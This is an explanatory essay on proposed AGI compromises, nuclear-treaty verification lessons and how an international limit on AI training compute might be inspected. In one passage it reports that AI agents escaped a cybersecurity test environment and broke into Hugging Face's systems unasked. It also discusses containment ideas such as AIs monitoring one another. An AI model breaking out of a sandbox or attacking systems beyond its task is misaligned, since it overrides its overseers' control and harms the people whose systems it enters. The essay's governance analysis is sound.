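# Three Proposed Compromises on AGI Development and How They Fail: International Limits, Narrow AI First, and Open or Distributed Development

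## Why a middle path between racing and halting is proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about how fast they should go and whether they should continue at all. Some want AGI as soon as possible, for its benefits or because they fear that a rival country will get it first. Others want the work to stop, at least until researchers can show that the result would be safe. Three compromises lie between these positions. One would let development continue under strict international rules. Another would hold back general AI while developing AI for particular tasks. The third would spread the technology across many owners, so that no single company or state controls it.

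### The terms of the dispute

The definition of AGI is debatable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. A clear example would be a single system that could argue a tax case, repair a broken database, plan a chemistry experiment, and learn an unfamiliar office job much as a new employee does. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than people at nearly all mental tasks, such as a system that outperformed the best specialists in medicine, law, engineering and military planning. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best players of the board game Go but can do nothing else.

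Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through a computer, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP when they run for 100 days at 40% of that speed. The finished model's internal numbers are its weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can run the model on their own machines without asking its developer.

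An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the agents found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's production systems, although nobody had asked them to attack the company.

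Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described an early form of it. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Volume of code is a loose measure of research progress, but Anthropic presented the figures as a step towards self-improvement without meaningful human involvement, which it thought might come soon.

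### What each side hopes for and fears

The case for developing AI quickly begins with medicine. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly raise economic growth, although the essay argues for slower progress. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and on this view every year of delay means more such deaths. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that continued scaling of AI would likely bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which AI may not speed up much.

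Fear of China motivates this argument at least as much as hope does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race. Money is also at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

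Those who want a halt mainly fear that people will build systems more capable than themselves and then be unable to direct or stop them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of this outcome, says some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%. Soares argues that engineers who disagreed in this way about a bridge would close it at once. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, but the argument relies only on the lower ones.

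Misuse is a more familiar worry, because systems that find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. Another worry is about power, since a company or government that controls AI capable of replacing whole organisations of people may no longer need anyone's consent.

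Few people on either side want a race without limits or an unconditional halt. The Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. On the other side, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails". National rivalry can also be a reason for restraint as well as speed. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with the United States overtaken, trigger a war while it lasted, or leave no human government in control of the outcome. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

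### From a six-month pause to "Pacing the Frontier"

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea of a slowdown to a wide public on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it sought no ban on AI research in general or on products already in use, but the laboratories continued training.

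Amodei thinks the request made little sense at the time because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This answers only part of the letter, because auditing bodies and safety protocols also take time to set up, and that work can begin without a dangerous model to study.

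By late 2026 the objection was no longer convincing. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Models could now break into computer systems and do a growing share of the research behind their successors. Harms that had been hypothetical had begun to happen on a small scale, so researchers could study them. There was also less time to do so, as AI had, by Amodei's account, been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

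The companies' public positions changed over the same months. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day), according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo. The disclosure about Hugging Face came on 21 July.

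A week later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and by early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

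So the request had shrunk since 2023 from a pause to the means of having one, and it now came from people inside the laboratories, where before it had come mostly from outside. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn: 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These small shares include many of the most senior people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Soares thought it understated the danger. Zvi would also have gone further, but he defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

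The signatories cited competitive pressure as the reason worried companies would still need to ask the government to act, and Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, two laboratories would each rather both slow down than both race. Yet each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it pulls ahead of a slow rival and keeps level with a fast one. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had been able to commit each other to slowing down.

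David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejected this reasoning when Amodei called for pacing in September and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Sacks said that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down without waiting for permission, and that they should stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic when they faced huge liability for any damaging cyberattack. Another objection to the model is that winning a race may be worth nothing if, as Rendall and colleagues argue, the race may end with nobody in control. A laboratory or state that believes this has little reason to race against a rival that has stopped, but it needs a way to know that the rival really has stopped. Much of the argument over the compromises is about whether anyone can verify that.

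Most of the wider American public thinks AI is developing too quickly. In a poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 24–28 September, 64% held this view, about a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points either way (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, before the disclosures of that spring and summer, so the year's events seem to have changed opinion among the public much less than among the companies. Neither poll question covered what anyone should do about the pace, so the results do not show support for a particular treaty or ban.

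### The three compromises

Of the three proposals, controlled acceleration limits the pace of development, the hybrid approach limits the kinds of systems that are built, and open or distributed development limits the concentration of control.

Controlled acceleration means continuing development at a pace set by binding rules and checked by inspectors, eventually across borders. Its supporters agree with advocates of speed that the technology should be developed for its medical and economic benefits, and that no country should have to stop while a rival continues. They agree with advocates of a halt that new capabilities must sometimes wait for safety work to catch up. Versions range from Amodei's plan, which starts with outside evaluators inside each company, to international limits on training like those that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors explore in a scenario called Plan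 A. Nolan reports that some experts see nuclear arms control as a model. The usual objection is that a state may refuse to join, join but hide a project from inspectors, or leave when it sees an advantage. Rendall and colleagues suggest that compliance is harder to police for AI than for weapons because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

The hybrid approach slows or bars general AI while advancing narrow AI. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* sets out a detailed version, using the name "Tool AI" for systems that stay under human control. It would rule out systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once, and permit most others. Advocates of speed would keep a large AI industry and powerful tools for biologists and chemists, while advocates of a halt would get a ban on AGI and superintelligence. The drawback is delay, and the essay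 acknowledges that cures for all diseases would take longer. Critics argue that AGI would still arrive indirectly. Developers might gradually broaden narrow systems, or connect many of them until the whole had general ability that no part had alone, an outcome known as patchwork AGI. The essay itself recommends composite systems that are highly general and highly capable as a whole, provided people can monitor and control them, so the proposal depends on people remaining able to do so as the parts improve.

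Open or distributed development means publishing models for anyone to use, or building and governing them across many independent owners. It gives advocates of speed nearly all they want, since it does not slow development. It offers advocates of a halt an answer to their fear of concentrated power, and it addresses their other fears with the theory that many capable systems in many hands will keep one another in check. Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, bases safety on a balance of power in *The Future is for Everyone*, and the AI researcher Goertzel argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that open and decentralised AGI is the best way to avoid catastrophe. *Keep The Future Human* doubts that open models would disperse power much, given that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. Critics more often object that open release spreads uncontrolled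 systems. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anthropic notably did not sign a public letter in favour of open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download. Willison recounts that Amodei warned of their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but insisted that Anthropic had never advocated banning them.

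## Nuclear treaties as a model: how they verify and where they failed

Supporters of controlled acceleration look to nuclear arms control as a model because inspectors have checked compliance with its treaties for decades, in countries that distrusted one another and in some that were cheating.

### From international ownership to inspection

The first proposal for nuclear control was the Baruch Plan, which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have given an international body control of uranium and other raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The officials and scientists behind the idea doubted that inspectors could catch a government diverting material from plants it ran itself, so instead of relying on inspection, they proposed that no government should run such plants.

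The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which examine this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. They conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

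The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and can expect help developing it, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

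Inspection therefore falls almost entirely on the countries without weapons. The five accept it voluntarily, and only in "selected facilities", according to the IAEA, which carries out the inspections. An AI agreement would instead have to inspect the countries furthest ahead, the United States and China, because they are the ones it most needs to restrain. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a closer precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They see no comparable understanding about AI yet.

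### How inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls its checks safeguards. A government first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Plant operators then keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples for a laboratory. They also check that the building matches its declared design. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens near it. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field. Its inspection staff is fairly small, with 350 inspectors according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

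Nobody could account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA works with a "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. Critics have long said that the significant quantities are set too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

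A threshold like this lets inspectors check a sample instead of the whole store. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wants 8 kg must empty eight of them. If inspectors open a random quarter of the cans, they have a 75% chance of missing any given empty can and a chance of about 0.75^8, or 10%, of missing all eight. Opening 100 cans therefore gives a 90% chance of discovering the theft, the figure the IAEA uses for a "high" probability of detection. To detect the loss of a single kilogram with the same confidence, inspectors would have to open 360 cans.

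The agency bases its deadlines on estimates of how long a government would need to turn diverted material into bomb components if everything else were ready. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds one to three weeks, and material inside spent reactor fuel one to three months. The standard goals are to detect a diversion within one month for material that is ready for weapons use, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. With a quantity and a deadline, the agency can work out how many containers to open and how often to visit, and a government knows in advance what inspectors will ask of it. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so inspectors could meet it and still detect a diversion too late to prevent a bomb.

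Accounting is also weaker where material flows through a plant as liquid or powder. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A patient government could hide a diversion within that uncertainty, so the agency adds seals, cameras and checks on how the plant is operating.

### Where the treaties failed

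Iraq showed that a government could pass inspections and still build a weapons programme. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha close to those they had been visiting. The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been accurate, but the weapons work used undeclared material and plants.

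In 1993 the agency began reforms that led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts the protocol gives the agency more information about its nuclear industry and access to places beyond its declared plants, where inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency can then draw a conclusion about the country as a whole, including whether it sees signs of undeclared nuclear work. But the protocol is optional, and at the end of 2023 it was in force in 142 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and has not applied it since February 2021.

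North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and inspectors caught it cheating in 1992, when samples from its plants showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A decade of crises and partial deals followed. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the member itself judges whether they have. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It remains the only country to have left, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The withdrawal clause lets a country build up civilian plants and expertise with foreign help while it is a member, and then leave with them.

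The nuclear deal with Iran was working before it collapsed. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the terms, and Iran then gradually abandoned them. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

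The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it before the attacks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size or whereabouts. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan a year earlier.

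In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran argues that attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards unworkable. Its lawmakers are discussing withdrawal from the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Military action may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but it also left the IAEA knowing much less about the programme.

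New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Verification worked for years between two hostile powers, but it stopped when their wider relationship broke down.

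The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose defence and commercial secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection.

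Better inspection would probably have helped in Iraq and might have helped in the Soviet Union. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors reported serious problems while there was still time to act, but other governments could not agree on a response or make one work.

### What the treaties achieved

When diplomats were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), some forecasts predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years. Almost sixty years later there are nine: the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its records. Between 1988 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Each also stationed inspectors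 outside a missile factory in the other's country.

The NPT is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. American security guarantees gave Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build them, and making bomb material is slow and expensive. Inspection still helps, because a country that wants its neighbours to stay unarmed has more reason to do the same if it has evidence that they are complying. Intrusive inspection later worked well in Iraq. In early 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and searches after the American-led invasion found none either.

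### How far the analogy holds for AI

Hatz defends the comparison with nuclear weapons, though not as a source of ready-made institutions. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction to describe rival states that could each sabotage the other's AI projects. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan and the Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord takes the spying as evidence that a leading AI project could not keep its ideas secret long enough to do its safety work at the last moment. The history also makes radical ideas for AI easier to discuss, because serious governments once discussed international ownership of nuclear technology.

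Much of the literature Hatz covers is sceptical about copying the IAEA, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, companies lead the field, and no event has produced the agreement about danger that Hiroshima did. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is a reasonable argument for studying the history, but a weaker one for a treaty. The review may also make the analogy look stronger than it is, because Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI.

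The comparison is strongest on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes Sastry and colleagues' description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning outsiders can find it, deny it to others and count it. Baker, who is also one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks a focus on chips could make AI verification about as hard as the nuclear verification that inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare the methods in advance.

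Large data centres are easy to spot, but a training run leaves no radioactive traces, so inspectors could not detect an undeclared one by swabbing walls, as they can with uranium. Even so, nuclear facilities are not always easy to find. Iran built centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow before telling the International Atomic Energy Agency about them.

Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to about 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%, so a stock at 60% raises suspicion by itself. AI models have no equivalent measure, since the same model can serve both defenders and attackers. Counting chips would show where they are but not what they are computing. Hickey therefore recommends designing AI systems so that inspectors can tell permitted ones from restricted ones.

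The nuclear analogy fails most seriously because model weights can be copied. If a government removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short, and nuclear accounting depends on detecting that shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. An inspector could account for every chip in a country and still miss a stolen model running on a modest number of them. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour hardware controls, concede that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

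Critics also point out that governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies are building advanced AI. This difference matters less for inspection, because private companies own many of the reactors that the agency inspects, and governments pass their duty to keep accounts on to these companies through regulation. The harder problem is that AI companies understand the technology better than the officials who would have to negotiate and enforce a treaty.

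The speed of AI progress may be the largest obstacle to a treaty. The agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give identical significant quantities, because the physics of a bomb does not change. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaty thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and cite Heim and Koessler's view that regulators should revise such figures as often as "every couple of months". Governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq. AI went from GPT-4 to a system that solved a Millennium Prize problem in little more than half that time.

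## How an international limit on AI training would work

Two groups have worked out in detail what a treaty on AI training might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt lasting until people know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, in which the same two countries continue developing AI at a speed they set together. The two plans would use much the same inspectors and chip counts, but the halt agreement is stricter because it would hold AI capabilities roughly where they are.

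### The halt agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their limits on training compute. They would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. Smaller runs would not need approval or monitoring.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ban's limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, because the ban covers only new training, but nobody could train another that large. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high could lead to human extinction.

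The Nvidia H100 is a common AI chip, and analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up computing power. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Many companies and some universities could afford that, so inspectors would have to watch far more organisations than the handful at the frontier.

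The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would make it impractical to break the training ban with a small private cluster. However, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the agreement would depend partly on developers asking for approval for runs just above that lower threshold.

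A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They expect other countries to join because of the two powers' influence, to get access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions.

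The council could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with information exchanges and building up to the full agreement.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

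The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming new models convinces the American government that it cannot control AI while racing China. The president proposes joint regulation. China agrees, partly because it shares the worry and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Instead of setting up a world regulator, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in notes to a podcast episode about the plan.

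From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train more capable models inside these data centres, under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They then put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems such as disease. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

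The planned stop is at that level because the AI Futures Project thinks people could still contain such systems even if some had goals of their own. The data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries would monitor one another's work and report anything suspicious to people. The AI Futures Project does not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence.

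Alexander also gives three reasons the plan does not simply keep AI at today's level. Arms treaties tend to collapse, as New START did, so the countries should use the time a treaty gives them. A small share of chips could stay hidden and eventually support a secret project. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors could not watch everyone who owns enough hardware. Scher and colleagues accept the same risks but think rushing to solve alignment is more dangerous than a long halt.

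The plan is less precise about who decides when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness about how companies train AI, but objects that it is only half a deal because it has no real decision procedures. For example, American evaluators might judge a new model safe while Chinese evaluators disagreed, and every month of argument would cost some company money. The halt agreement needs fewer such decisions because its limits stay in place unless the council changes them, although two rivals on a council can also deadlock. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts the plan's politics, arguing that a government that really believed superintelligence was coming would take over the AI companies instead of leaving the technology in private hands.

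### How inspectors would verify a limit

Inspectors would begin with the chips that already exist. Most are in large data centres, which are easy to spot, and inspectors could find many of the others through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of all chips. Scher and colleagues would add intelligence work, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would track old chips as well as new ones, although tracking only new ones would be easier. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but they argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

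New chips are easier to track because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Under Plan A, TSMC and its few competitors would ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would work in the factories to make sure the chips reached monitored data centres. American export controls already do a small part of this.

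Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must work out what the chips are computing. The first step is to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to a shared set of weights. Chips that serve users can work in much smaller groups and send out little more than text. Inspectors can detect this difference with taps on the network cables or sensors on the power supply.

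Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use most of the computing power. Developers also use finished models to write training text for new ones. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists how to count the computing used in such multi-stage training as an open research question.

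To check declared work, inspectors need records that the data centre's owner cannot alter afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information between the data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the data passing through. Changing a single letter of the data would change the hash. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data, so the owner can hand over the hashes without revealing secrets. An auditor later picks some of the hashes and asks for the data that produced them. If the owner supplies different data, its hash will not match the one recorded.

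The auditor must then determine whether the declared program produced the recorded output. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed environment in which separate machines rerun the computation and check one another. The environment releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as confirmation that the work was inference on an approved model. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, which is useful when each suspects the other of tampering with them.

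Auditors would need to repeat only a sample of the computations, just as nuclear inspectors need not open every can of plutonium. If 1% of a data centre's records conceal forbidden work and auditors check 300 at random, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Real checks would be less certain because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Auditors would have to accept small discrepancies, and a skilled cheat could try to hide forbidden work among them. Researchers have not yet shown how well repeating computations works against someone trying to evade detection.

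Finally, inspectors would look for undeclared work. At known sites, they would largely check that the hours of computing in the owner's records add up to the hours the chips were running. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every job. They conclude that simple logs would be too easy to falsify, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They designed the system to measure how companies divide their computing, not to enforce a ban, and an error of that size would be a problem for the halt agreement. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and 6% of those hours would be enough for about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, over half the maximum for a legal training run. Looking for chips at unknown sites would be a job for intelligence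 services as much as for inspectors.

Export licences, sales records, network taps and hashing all exist today, but nobody has combined them into a system that can monitor a large AI data centre when a determined government is trying to evade it. The sealed audit environment is still a design. Cryptographic proofs could verify a computation without repeating it, but researchers do not know how to make them practical for the largest models. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, but expect to need inspectors on site until engineers have developed it. One participant in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, an online discussion of the sealed environment, recommends checking inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

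Developers of these tools also need governments and companies to decide what they most want to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists possible claims, such as that a data centre is running a model that has passed certain safety tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Some tools can check several such claims and others only one.

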